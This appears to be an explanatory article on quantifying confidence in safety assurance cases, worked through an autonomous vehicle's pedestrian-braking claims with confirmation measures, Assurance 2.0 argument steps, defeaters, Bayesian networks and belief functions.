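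A developer can make the same mistake with C1 as Wald's clients. If the vehicle's own perception software labels the recorded traffic, any pedestrians it missed will be absent from the records, and the catalogue will appear to cover everyone. The 98% then applies only to pedestrians the software detected. To find the rest, people have to look through a sample of the raw recordings or use a different sensor.

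### How far a result should move the assessor

Assurance 2.0 takes its measures of strength from confirmation theory, the part of the philosophy of science that studies how far evidence supports a hypothesis. Let P(C) be the probability an assessor gives a claim before seeing the evidence, called the prior, and P(C|E) the probability afterwards, called the posterior. P(E|C) is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Two of the measures are:

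Good's measure = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

Keynes's measure = log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]

The first measure comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work during the Second World War, and the second from the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Taking the logarithm makes both measures positive for evidence that supports the claim, zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against it. The figures below use base-10 logarithms.

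Suppose the claim is that the vehicle brakes in time for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, and the assessor starts with a probability of 0.5. (This claim is separate from C1 to C3 and leaves their grades alone.) The developer runs a lenient simulation suite. A vehicle for which the claim is true passes with probability 0.95, and one for which it is false passes with probability 0.30. If the vehicle passes, Bayes' rule gives

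P(C|E) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.625 = 0.76.

If a strict suite replaces it, a good vehicle still passes with probability 0.95, but a bad one passes with probability only 0.05. The posterior becomes 0.475 / 0.500 = 0.95. A good vehicle is equally likely to pass either suite, so the entire gain comes from rejecting more bad vehicles.

A high posterior doesn't show that the evidence is strong, because it also depends on how confident the assessor was beforehand. Suppose the assessor was already 95% sure of the claim, and the developer then ran a trivial test suite that good vehicles pass with probability 0.95 and bad ones with probability 0.90. After a pass, the posterior is still about 0.95, and almost none of that confidence comes from the suite.

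| Suite | Prior | Pass if true | Pass if false | Posterior | Good | Keynes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| Trivial | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Good's measure does not depend on the prior. The assessor multiplies the prior odds by the ratio inside the logarithm, which is 19 for the strict suite. An assessor who starts at even odds ends at 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95, while a sceptic who starts at a probability of 0.10 ends at about 0.68. They can agree on how strong the test was even though they still disagree about the vehicle.

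Keynes's measure needs more care when claims start at different probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, so the measure can't exceed log 2, or about 0.30, for a claim that starts at 0.5. Evidence that raises a claim from 0.10 to 0.30 scores 0.48, well above the strict suite, though the claim is still probably false. Good's measure reverses the ranking, giving this evidence 0.59 and the strict suite 1.28. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that measures can disagree, but expect them to agree on the strong evidence that assurance usually needs. They like Keynes's measure because log [ P(E|C) / P(E) ] must give the same value, so a tool can collect both sets of judgements and flag any inconsistency. For the lenient suite, the ratios inside the logs are 0.76 / 0.5 and 0.95 / 0.625, which both equal 1.52.

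They do not want a numerical score to become a rigid test. It is usually enough for assessors to ask, in words, what they believed before seeing the evidence and whether the same evidence could have appeared if the claim were false.

A lenient test suite can still be worth running because a failure is strong evidence against the claim. A good vehicle fails the suite only one time in twenty, while a bad one fails seven times in ten, so a failure lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to about 0.07. This makes the suite an easy way to find bad software early in development.

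The calculation also shows how much independence matters. Suppose the vehicle passes the lenient suite and then a second suite with the same pass rates. If the results are independent once one knows whether the claim is true, the posterior rises from 0.76 to 0.91. But if both suites run in one simulator, a bad vehicle that passed the first may have, say, a 0.80 chance of passing the second, and the posterior then rises only to 0.79. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion algebraically. They find that new evidence helps most when it is unlikely given the old evidence alone but likely if the claim is also true. After a run of successful tests, they would look for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines the program without running it.

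A success can sometimes even count against a claim. Good imagined one world with a hundred ravens, all black, and another with a thousand black ravens and one white one, each with a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the world with the white raven, so picking a black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black. A log of a thousand successful emergency stops for pedestrians might be similar. It could come from a vehicle that brakes very well, or from one that often needs emergency stops because it approaches people too fast.

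### Simulation and track tests

Simulation covers the most conditions for the money. A developer can vary a child pedestrian's speed, the light and the road surface thousands of times overnight. But simulation is easy to overrate because all those runs depend on one simulator. If the simulated brakes are slightly better than the real ones, an unsafe vehicle can repeatedly pass tests it should fail, and more runs will not expose the error.

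That is why so much depends on the validation study behind C3. Agreement in 57 of 60 tests can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the tests. If the engineers tuned the simulator on those same 60 tests, they would expect good agreement even if it predicted other results poorly. Results the engineers had never seen would much better distinguish an accurate simulator from an inaccurate one, as would tests in the conditions where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, such as hard braking on a wet road or a pedestrian against a low sun.

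Track tests use the real vehicle, including its tyres and sensors, so their results are easier to trust than simulated ones. Their coverage is poor because each run takes time and a dummy must stand in for a child running in front of the car. They work best for checking the simulator and testing a few critical situations. Public-road driving uses neither a simulator nor dummies, but it produces evidence about rare collisions slowly.

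### Metrics for learned perception

Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a blog post about work by Benjamin Herd and Simon Burton, starts with a perception network's measured recall of 98%, meaning that the network found 98% of what it should have found. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurement gives a conservative estimate of 96%. Allowing also for what is known of the network's calibration, or how well its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, lowers the estimate to about 95%. The estimated misses therefore rise from two in a hundred to about five.

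Knowing a network's recall exactly does not establish that figure's relevance to safety. A network that misses pedestrians in a random 5% of camera frames may be harmless, because it processes another frame a fraction of a second later. A network with the same recall could kill pedestrians if it misses 5% of them throughout the vehicle's approach. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) complain more generally that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements, how to choose their target values, and how much confidence the results justify.

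Burton has worked on this problem for years. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, addressed the perception functions of highly automated vehicles. The fullest analysis is Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), which adapts four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to a recall figure, they run roughly as follows:

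- Level 1 is chance variation in the world itself.
- Level 2 is uncertainty in the estimate, which a confidence interval can express.
- Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and valid for the claim.
- Level 4 is doubt about whether anyone understands the situation well enough to say what would count as complete.

More test images narrow the confidence interval at level 2, but they do little at levels 3 and 4 if they all show the same suburb in sunny weather. Burton and Herd point out that a simple estimate of the failure rate treats every sampled input as equally likely, when some inputs are more common in traffic than others. If only one test image in ten shows a night scene, the estimate will be too low for a network that performs poorly in the dark and is used mostly after sunset. The people who labelled the images may also have overlooked some kinds of pedestrian more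 than others. Synthetic images reduce the labelling problem but may not look enough like real roads.

Burton and Herd then look for weak points in a safety argument for a pedestrian recognition network. The worst is the lack of a definition of "pedestrian", without which nobody can show that the data include every relevant kind of pedestrian. They rate this uncertainty as severe, possibly amounting to ignorance. A common safeguard is a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data, but it has a similar problem because its designers must define "unlike". The monitor is also hard to test because such inputs are rare.

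The proposed remedies mostly make the claim easier to support. The developer can restrict the conditions in which the vehicle drives, keep collecting evidence after deployment, and require the network to detect every obstacle, human or not. These are sensible, though the last helps less than it appears to, because the vehicle still has to tell a child from a bin to predict which will move.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine the gap between the assurance available for autonomous AI-based systems and that for conventional safety-critical ones. They identify extensions to existing methods that, combined in one framework, may reduce the gap somewhat. The pedestrian example suggests why this conclusion is modest, since a better metric cannot supply a missing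 definition.

### Audits and expert judgement

An audit needs a separate grade for each claim it supports. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to standards, most of which prescribe processes for each integrity level. But Reinhardt reports a lack of evidence that following a prescribed process achieves any particular level of integrity. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle rarely hits pedestrians, though it can be strong evidence that staff ran all sixty simulator tests as the procedure required. For this reason, Reinhardt gives process evidence the supporting role of showing that the evidence about the product is trustworthy.

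Expert judgement is hard to avoid and hard to check. Graydon recounts an exercise in which Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts how likely a system's probability of failure was to fall in each of six bands, then let them revise their answers in light of one another's views. Three doubters gave the system a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine still appeared to span two or three orders of magnitude. Agreement would not have shown that the estimates were accurate, because experts who have all read the same simulation report may share its mistakes.

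The 0.30 probability that a bad vehicle passes the lenient suite would normally be a judgement of this sort. If the true probability is 0.60, the posterior after a pass is 0.61 instead of 0.76. A developer can replace some of the guesswork by running deliberately faulty versions of the software through the suite and counting how many pass, although the count will only cover faults that somebody thought to put in.

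## How do grades combine into confidence in the top claim?

The simplest rule gives a claim the grade of its weakest subclaim. In the pedestrian example, C1 and C3 have grades of 0.90 and C2 has 0.97, so the top claim gets 0.90. The rule needs no arithmetic, so it also works when grades are words. Two "high" subclaims and one "medium" subclaim give a "medium" top claim. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, list this rule among the ready-made functions of their Certus language.

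Bloomfield and Rushby also call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon, and advise developers to aim for about the same high level in every claim. But giving the top claim the lowest grade among its subclaims ignores every doubt except the largest. Suppose an argument needs twenty subclaims. If nineteen are certain and one has a grade of 0.90, the top claim gets 0.90. It also gets 0.90 if all twenty have a grade of 0.90, although the chance that all twenty are true is only 0.12 if the grades are probabilities and the claims are independent.

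To do better, an assessor has to know how the claims logically depend on each other. A doubt about C3 matters much more if the top claim needs C1, C2 and C3 together than if any one of them is enough. In Assurance 2.0, assessors establish these dependencies before they calculate confidence.

### The five argument steps of Assurance 2.0

CAE lets an author join claims in almost any way. Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, which they call blocks:

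| Step | What it does | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | The vehicle is safe enough for pedestrians | It meets a stated limit on collisions |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about a different property or model | The vehicle meets the limit on the road | It meets the limit in simulation |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | The scenarios cover the ODD | They cover it by day; they cover it by night |
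| Calculation | Works out a figure from other figures | The overall collision rate is r | The rates by day and by night, and the distance driven in each |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | Outcomes agreed in 57 of 60 paired tests | The simulator validation report |

A case usually starts with concretion. Substitutions then lead from claims about safety to claims about things engineers can measure. Decomposition or calculation splits the case into branches where needed, and each branch ends in evidence.

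The main step in the pedestrian example is a substitution from simulation to the road. A strict author would make C2 the only subclaim of this step and turn C1 and C3 into side claims that justify the substitution. This would change the diagram without changing the logic, because "if the side claim is true, the subclaims imply the parent claim" means the same as "the side claim and the subclaims together imply the parent claim". A side claim therefore counts like any other subclaim, and the example can keep its three subclaims and its one side claim, which is that the three subclaims are together sufficient.

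Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and side claim are. An inductive step only makes the parent claim plausible. They object that such a step always contains an unstated doubt, since otherwise it would be deductive. If an author can't make a step deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby accept an inductive one but want the gap recorded, for instance as an unsupported subclaim that reads "something missing here".

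An extra subclaim can close a gap such as the mismatch between software releases. Alternatively, C1, C2 and C3 can support a weaker claim, that the simulated release would meet the limit on the road, and a new step above that claim can add that the vehicle runs this release. The second option is useful late in a project because it barely changes an argument that reviewers have already checked.

The justification for a step may be long, as with a full account of when simulated braking predicts real braking. Bloomfield and Rushby would put such an account in a "theory" separate from the argument, which specialists review and other cases can reuse. The safety case then has to show only that the theory is credible and that it applies to the simulator used.

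### Soundness before probability

Before calculating anything, reviewers make a yes-or-no judgment about whether the case is sound. Each step must use exactly the claim that the step below it establishes. Every branch must end in evidence or a stated assumption, and no objection may remain open unless the developer has knowingly accepted it. Reviewers must also agree that the justification for each step holds and that the evidence is weighty enough, which they can judge with the confirmation measures described earlier.

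This standard is less strict than soundness in formal logic, because the premises need only be "reasonable or plausible". Checking it is still laborious because the claims are in ordinary language. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Clarissa, a prototype toolset for Assurance 2.0, automates part of the work. A case author records which object each statement is about, which property it has and in which environment. The software translates these entries into logical rules and searches them for contradictions and gaps.

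Murugesan and colleagues show what such a search should catch with a case arguing that Tim, a college student, can safely drive a teenager to a football game. One subclaim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial to his good driving might mention a minor one. His licence might also be from a different state than the one hosting the game.

A yes-or-no answer about soundness can't show that one sound case is stronger than another. If reviewers lower their threshold for evidence, the developer can run fewer tests and the case remains sound, though it deserves less confidence. That may be acceptable for a less critical system, and Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities to track how much confidence is lost.

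Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only for sound cases. Graydon and Holloway had shown that twelve published methods for quantifying confidence could give implausible results, and Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were trying to measure confidence and check the logic at the same time. Probability is poorly suited to checking logic. If the developer installs a different software release from the one it simulated, an assessor can still combine the grades of C1, C2 and C3 into a reasonably high probability, but it will apply to the simulated release rather than the installed one.

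### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

Leave the side claim out for a moment and suppose that C1, C2 and C3 really are enough. If they are also independent, so that learning that one is true would not change the probability of the others, the chance that all three are true is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.786.

Independence is a strong assumption here. The developer might have used the same traffic recordings to choose the scenarios for C1 and to set the dummies' walking speeds for C3. If so, bad recordings could undermine both claims.

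A more cautious assessor can add up the doubts instead. The doubt about a claim is one minus the confidence in it, so the total doubt is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.23, and the chance that all three claims are true is at least 0.77. To see why, suppose there are a hundred equally likely possibilities. C1 is false in ten of them, C2 in three and C3 in ten. At most 23 of the hundred therefore contain a false claim, and fewer do if two claims are false in the same one. All three claims are true in the remaining 77 or more.

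The overlap is greatest when C1 and C3 are false in the same ten worlds and C2 is false in three of those ten. All three claims are then true in ninety worlds, so the weakest-link figure of 0.90 is the upper limit.

A grade of 0.95 for the side claim allows for a one-in-twenty chance that the three subclaims leave something out. It lowers the product to 0.786 × 0.95 = 0.746 and raises the total doubt to 0.28.

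| Rule | C1 to C3 | With the side claim | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.77 | 0.72 | No two of the claims can be false together |
| Product | 0.786 | 0.746 | The claims are independent |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | The other claims are false only when the weakest one is |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the sum of doubts as exact when the doubts are independent. This is wrong because independent doubts sometimes occur together, and the sum then counts the overlap twice.

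Bloomfield and Rushby call the product rule "aggressive" and expect any reasonable estimate to lie between the sum-of-doubts and product results, here 0.72 and 0.746. That range is too narrow when claims share a cause of failure. They give the example of an operating system whose kernel keeps tasks separate in time and memory. Suppose that a faulty kernel is the only thing that could break either separation, and that the chance of a fault is 0.10. The probability that both claims are true is then 0.90, but the product rule gives 0.81. A shared cause raises the risk of overconfidence in a different calculation, where an assessor counts two pieces of evidence as separate support for one claim.

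An assessor can also make the product exact by grading each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. If C1 is true, the traffic recordings are probably good, which also makes C3 more likely. The assessor might therefore grade C3 at 0.95 given C1 and C2, and the product for the three subclaims becomes 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.829. Bloomfield and Rushby defend the product rule partly by arguing that assessors of a sound case already judge each claim assuming the rest of the case holds. Some assessors may do this, but a specialist who grades a simulator study without reading the rest of the case does not.

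These figures give the probability that every claim in the argument is true. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as confidence in the top claim, but the probability that the vehicle meets the collision limit could be higher, because the vehicle might meet the limit even if the simulator predicts road behaviour badly. So if the grades are right, 0.72 is a safe lower bound for the top claim, but 0.90 limits only how much support this argument can provide.

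### Why large cases score low

Small doubts add up quickly. With twenty independent subclaims, each at 0.99 confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 0.82 and adding the doubts gives a lower bound of 0.80, while the weakest-link rule still gives 0.99.

Real cases are much larger. Diemert and Weber found an average of 110 pieces of evidence in six published arguments, including one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. If each piece supported its claim with a confidence of 0.99, the product would be 0.33. The doubts would add up to 1.1, so the sum of doubts would not guarantee any confidence in the top claim. To reach even 0.90 confidence in the top claim, each piece would need a confidence of about 0.999.

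*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports this problem in a fragment of a case about cyberattacks. The fragment claimed that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days of the attack appearing. The calculation used invented grades for seven inputs, some as low as 0.6. Multiplying the grades gave a confidence of 0.2. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gave a negative number, which the paper rounded up to zero. For a confidence of 0.95 in this one claim, all seven inputs would have needed grades of about 0.993.

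Under both rules, the result depends only on the grades of the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the argument, not on the argument's shape, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. Adding detail can raise or lower the result. Each further claim with any doubt attached lowers it, which seems to penalise thorough developers, but a more detailed argument can also earn better grades. Suppose the developer replaces C3 with three claims, one each for the simulator's accuracy about braking, sensors and pedestrian movement. If the evidence for each deserves 0.98, their product is 0.94, better than the original 0.90. If each deserves only 0.95, the product is 0.86, because the extra detail has exposed doubts that the single grade did not reflect.

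Bloomfield and Rushby also let the assessor multiply the result of a step by a factor f, to reflect how well the author justified that step. Their example is DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. For less critical software, a developer can argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. For more critical software, the argument must go through low-level requirements, which takes more evidence but replaces one large step with two smaller ones that are easier to justify. The factor can offset the penalty for the longer argument. But an assessor can also easily choose a factor that gives the result they want, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* objects that such adjustments make assessments hard to reproduce or compare.

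Bloomfield and Rushby use the calculation mainly to compare versions of a case and to decide where more work would help, and they put little weight on the final figure. In the pedestrian example, raising C2 from 0.97 to 0.99 would lift the product from 0.746 to 0.762, while raising C3 from 0.90 to 0.95 would lift it to 0.788. A developer who could make only one of these improvements would do better to improve the simulator study. Under the weakest-link rule, neither change would raise the result, because C1 would still be at 0.90.

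### Defeaters and residual doubts

The grades matter little if the case overlooks a serious objection. Assurance 2.0 therefore asks developers and reviewers to look for defeaters and to attach each one to the part of the case it challenges. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by their target:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For C3, it might be that the real car needs two metres more than the simulated one to stop on a wet road.
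- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a badly calibrated speed sensor on the test track.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference. The 57 matching results may be accurate, but a dummy does not turn back halfway across the road as a child might.

If a reviewer attaches the objection about dummies to C3, Clarissa treats C3 as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the top claim. It does not treat C3 as false, because the simulator might predict real pedestrians' behaviour well even though nobody has tested this. On a strict reading, confidence in the top claim is then zero. For exploratory work, an assessor can override this and keep some or all of the earlier figure.

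The developer might refute the objection, for example with recordings showing that pedestrians who turn back hardly affect how well the simulator predicts collisions. C3 then regains its support, and the objection and answer can stay on file for later reviewers with the same worry. If the objection is correct, the developer has to change the argument or the vehicle, unless the problem is small enough to accept as a residual doubt.

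In Certus, Diemert and Weber allow a defeater to be more or less credible, so a moderately convincing objection can lower a grade without eliminating it. This is closer to how people usually respond to an objection. The stricter rule in Assurance 2.0 has a practical advantage, because nobody can call a case complete while such an objection remains unanswered.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends countering developers' confirmation bias with challengers from elsewhere in the company and then from outside it. It cites an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Reviewers can also work from a list of common problems, such as *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). One of its seven broad categories is logical fallacies, which it notes are often subtle and hard to identify. Bloomfield and Rushby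 compare the search for problems to hazard analysis, which engineers judge by the quality of the method and the care taken rather than by the number of hazards found.

Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by risk, which is how likely the problem is multiplied by how much harm it would do. A significant doubt is too serious to accept. A minor one is tolerable alone, but minor doubts can add up, so ten might be acceptable and a hundred not. Negligible doubts stay harmless even in large numbers. One of their examples of accumulation is a self-driving car's vision system, which may fail quite often because it has many reasons to misread a scene, even though each is very rare.

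*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* observes that Assurance 2.0 has no set method for estimating these risks. They can be hardest to estimate where the estimate matters most. To call the doubt about dummies minor, the developer would have to know how often pedestrians turn back and how often the simulator then wrongly predicts a safe outcome. The doubt exists because nobody ran tests with more realistic dummies, which would have helped to answer this.

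The label also affects the arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby leave residual doubts out of the basic calculation because they consider the risk insignificant, so accepting the doubt about dummies would leave the top claim at 0.746. An assessor can lower the figure by hand. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a pattern that makes this adjustment explicit by turning a claim's defeaters into an additional amount of doubt, d. If d is 0.05 for the dummies, C3 drops to 0.85 and the product to 0.705.

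Residual defeaters can make a large difference in a real case. Five of the six arguments that Diemert and Weber examined list between 7 and 37 of them each. If the pedestrian case had twenty, each with a 1% chance of invalidating the argument, the sum of doubts would guarantee a confidence of only 0.52 instead of 0.72. A developer who leaves residual defeaters out of the sum should therefore explain why each one is harmless. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for dismissing a defeater and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can reconsider the dismissal if circumstances change.

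### Counting resolved defeaters

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed a measure of confidence that uses no probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes it as a pair of numbers, x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. They called it a Baconian probability after Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. If reviewers have raised eight objections to the pedestrian case and the developer has resolved seven, confidence is 7|8, or "seven out of eight". It is not 0.875, because the count doesn't measure how likely the top claim is to be true.

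The count is easy to produce and shows how many objections remain open. It also rises as more objections are raised and resolved, whereas under the product rule each new claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. But every objection counts the same, so the count would be 7|8 whether the open one was a missing signature or a fault in the simulated brakes. A developer could also raise seventy trivial objections, resolve them all and report 77|78. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this kind of gaming, and *Defeater Cards* refers to "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

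Safety researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence. Some think it only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised the objection, while others think the developer deserves some credit for finding a possible flaw and dealing with it. If grades are probabilities, the answer depends on whether the assessor had already allowed for the objection when setting the grade. If 0.03 of the 0.10 doubt about C3 was about unrealistic dummies, refuting that objection should raise C3 to about 0.93. If the assessor had never thought of dummies, C3 goes back to 0.90, and the assessor might reasonably wonder what else they had overlooked.

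## How do Bayesian networks, belief functions and subjective logic carry confidence upward?

C1 and C3 both have a grade of 0.90, but a single probability can hide different kinds of doubt. Suppose the comparison with recorded traffic found a few situations that match no scenario in the catalogue. That is some evidence that C1 is false, and addressing it requires new scenarios. Almost nothing suggests that C3 is false, but a lot remains unknown after only sixty tests, all with dummies, so more tests are needed.

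Single grades also do not show that C2 and C3 depend on the same simulator, where one software fault could make both claims false. Bayesian networks can represent this kind of dependence. Belief functions and subjective logic instead separate disbelief in a claim from ignorance about it. None of the three does both well in the forms that safety engineers have proposed.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each claim or event to whatever it influences. Each item with incoming arrows has a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for each combination of values of the items that influence it. Judea Pearl introduced these networks in 1988, and Diemert's *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026) reviews how safety engineers adopted them. In 2003, for example, Guo built one that mirrored the compliance requirements of an industrial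 safety standard. The networks appealed partly because they could include influences, such as developers' skill, that an analysis of component failures leaves out.

The top claim of the pedestrian case has three subclaims, so its table needs eight rows. Each further subclaim doubles the number, and ten would need 1,024. Hobbs and Lloyd, whose method Diemert treats as typical, avoid this with a formula called a noisy-AND:

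P(top claim) = (1 − k) × the product of (1 − w) over all false subclaims

The leak, k, is the chance that the top claim is false even though every subclaim is true. This is the doubt about the side claim, so a side claim graded 0.95 gives k = 0.05. Each subclaim also has a weight, w, which is the proportion of the remaining belief in the top claim that is lost if that subclaim is false. The assessor chooses w by imagining that everything else is perfect and judging how much this one failure would matter.

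If all the weights are 1, the network reproduces the 0.746 that multiplication gave. To allow for a vehicle that meets the collision limit even though C1 or C3 is false, an assessor could lower the weights of those two claims to 0.8:

| C1 | C2 | C3 | Probability of the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.95 |
| False | True | True | 0.19 |
| True | True | False | 0.19 |
| False | True | False | 0.038 |
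| Either | False | Either | 0 |

Averaging over the rows, with grades of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.90, gives 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.97 × 0.92 = 0.780. A weight of 0.8 reduces a doubt of 0.10 to 0.08, so each grade of 0.90 contributes a factor of 0.92.

In the last row, C2 and C3 are both false, so the vehicle fails in a simulator that doesn't predict performance on the road. That failure is weak evidence about the vehicle, so the top claim should be open, but the shortcut formula gives it a probability of zero. An assessor who notices this can fill in the full table by hand.

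### Two claims, one simulator

Suppose the simulator may have a fault that stops it recording glancing collisions. The results would then undercount the simulated pedestrians the vehicle hits, which threatens C2, and would poorly predict outcomes on the road, which threatens C3. The assessor adds the fault to the network, with arrows to both claims, and gives it a probability of 0.10. All the figures here are invented.

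| | If the fault exists | If it does not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C2 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Probability of C3 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The overall grades are unchanged. If C1 is independent of the fault, the probability that all three claims are true is

0.90 × (0.10 × 0.79 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.799.

This is slightly higher than the 0.786 for independent claims, because the doubts now overlap. The shared simulator is dangerous when the assessor has not considered that it could be faulty. Such an assessor would have graded C2 at 0.99 and C3 at 0.98, and reached 0.873.

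The network is most useful when new evidence arrives. If an auditor replays the simulated runs and finds enough unrecorded collisions to show that C2 is false, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the fault from 0.10 to 0.70. The probability of C3 falls from 0.90 to 0.42, although nobody has repeated a physical test. Multiplying separate grades would have left C3 at 0.90. If the developer instead confirms the fault before learning anything else about C2 or C3, the probability that all three claims are true drops to 0.128.

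But somebody has to supply the 0.10 and the 0.18, and the network treats them as ordinary probabilities whether they come from years of fault records or from a guess. Diemert notes that probability theory represents ignorance by making all outcomes equally likely. A fault that nobody has looked for then gets the same probability, 0.5, as one found in half of all simulators.

### Belief functions

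In Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, the belief for a claim, the belief against it and the uncommitted belief add up to one. Plausibility is one minus the belief against the claim, so it is the most that belief could become if all the open questions turned out well. The pedestrian grades might divide like this:

| Claim | For | Against | Uncommitted | Belief to plausibility |
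|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: the scenarios cover the ODD | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| C2: the vehicle meets the criterion in simulation | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| C3: the simulation predicts road behaviour | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.82 to 0.98 |

Few assessors could produce such numbers unaided. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, ask for two verbal judgements instead. The decision is "acceptable", "tolerable", "opposable" or "rejectable", and depends on the balance between evidence for and against. The confidence has six levels from "lack of confidence" to "for sure", and depends on how much evidence is still missing. With evenly spaced levels, the decisions become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the confidence levels run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Then

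belief = confidence × decision

plausibility = 1 − confidence × (1 − decision)

"With very high confidence tolerable" means a belief of 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 and a plausibility of 0.73. If there is no evidence, the decision makes no difference, so the four "lack of confidence" assessments merge into one. The resulting scale is triangular, and assessors can drag a marker around it on a screen.

The steps are coarse for a safety case. C1 has 0.90 of its belief committed, halfway between "with very high confidence" (0.8) and "for sure" (1). C2 rounds to "for sure acceptable" and C3 to "with very high confidence acceptable", so their beliefs become 1 and 0.8. The product of the three beliefs is then 0.80 if the assessor rounds C1 up and 0.64 if they round it down.

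How grades combine depends on the kind of argument. Cyra and Górski give one rule for premises that are jointly necessary and sufficient, so that a single false one makes the conclusion false. Belief in the conclusion is the product of the beliefs, and its plausibility, if the inference itself is certain, is the product of the plausibilities. With the unrounded values for C1 to C3:

belief = 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.662

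plausibility = 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.922

A second rule covers premises that are sufficient but not necessary. A false premise is then not evidence against the conclusion, so belief is still 0.662 but plausibility is always 1. This fits the pedestrian case better, since a bad simulator doesn't show that the vehicle exceeds the limit. In both rules, doubt about the inference increases ignorance about the conclusion. If belief in the side claim is 0.95, belief in the top claim falls to 0.629.

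When several independent arguments support the same claim, their combined support is stronger than that of any one alone. Two validation studies that each earn C3 the rating "with high confidence acceptable" have a belief of 0.6 apiece and together give 0.84, provided the studies are independent. If one study supports C3 and the other opposes it equally strongly, the formula gives 0.24 for, 0.24 against and 0.52 uncommitted. It counts the conflict as ignorance, which seems right, but a reader who sees only the result can't tell whether the studies disagreed or there were too few of them.

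Cyra and Górski use a weighted average for premises that each cover part of the conclusion. This suits a claim about a patient's general health, one of their examples, but it would suit C1 to C3 poorly because strong simulation results would partly make up for an untrustworthy simulator.

Cyra and Górski had no evidence that people space the verbal levels evenly, so they ran an experiment with 31 final-year master's students in information technology. Each student attended a two-hour lecture, then applied one type of argument to five small cases, judging the conclusion for ten sets of premise grades in each case. Each student later repeated ten of these judgements. Cyra and Górski kept 24 questionnaires after dropping incomplete ones, one from a student who cheated, and some whose answers seemed unreasonable. They then adjusted the spacing of the levels to fit the students' answers.

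After this adjustment, the rules' results typically differed from a student's judgement by 0.90 to 1.10 levels on the confidence scale. That is about as much as students' own answers varied when they repeated a judgement (0.84 to 1.03 levels). The fit is decent, but Cyra and Górski measured accuracy on the same data they had used to set the spacing, and matching the students' judgements doesn't show that those judgements were right. The variation in students' answers also means that a careful person could easily rate a claim "high" one day and "very high" another.

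### Trustworthy evidence and appropriate inferences

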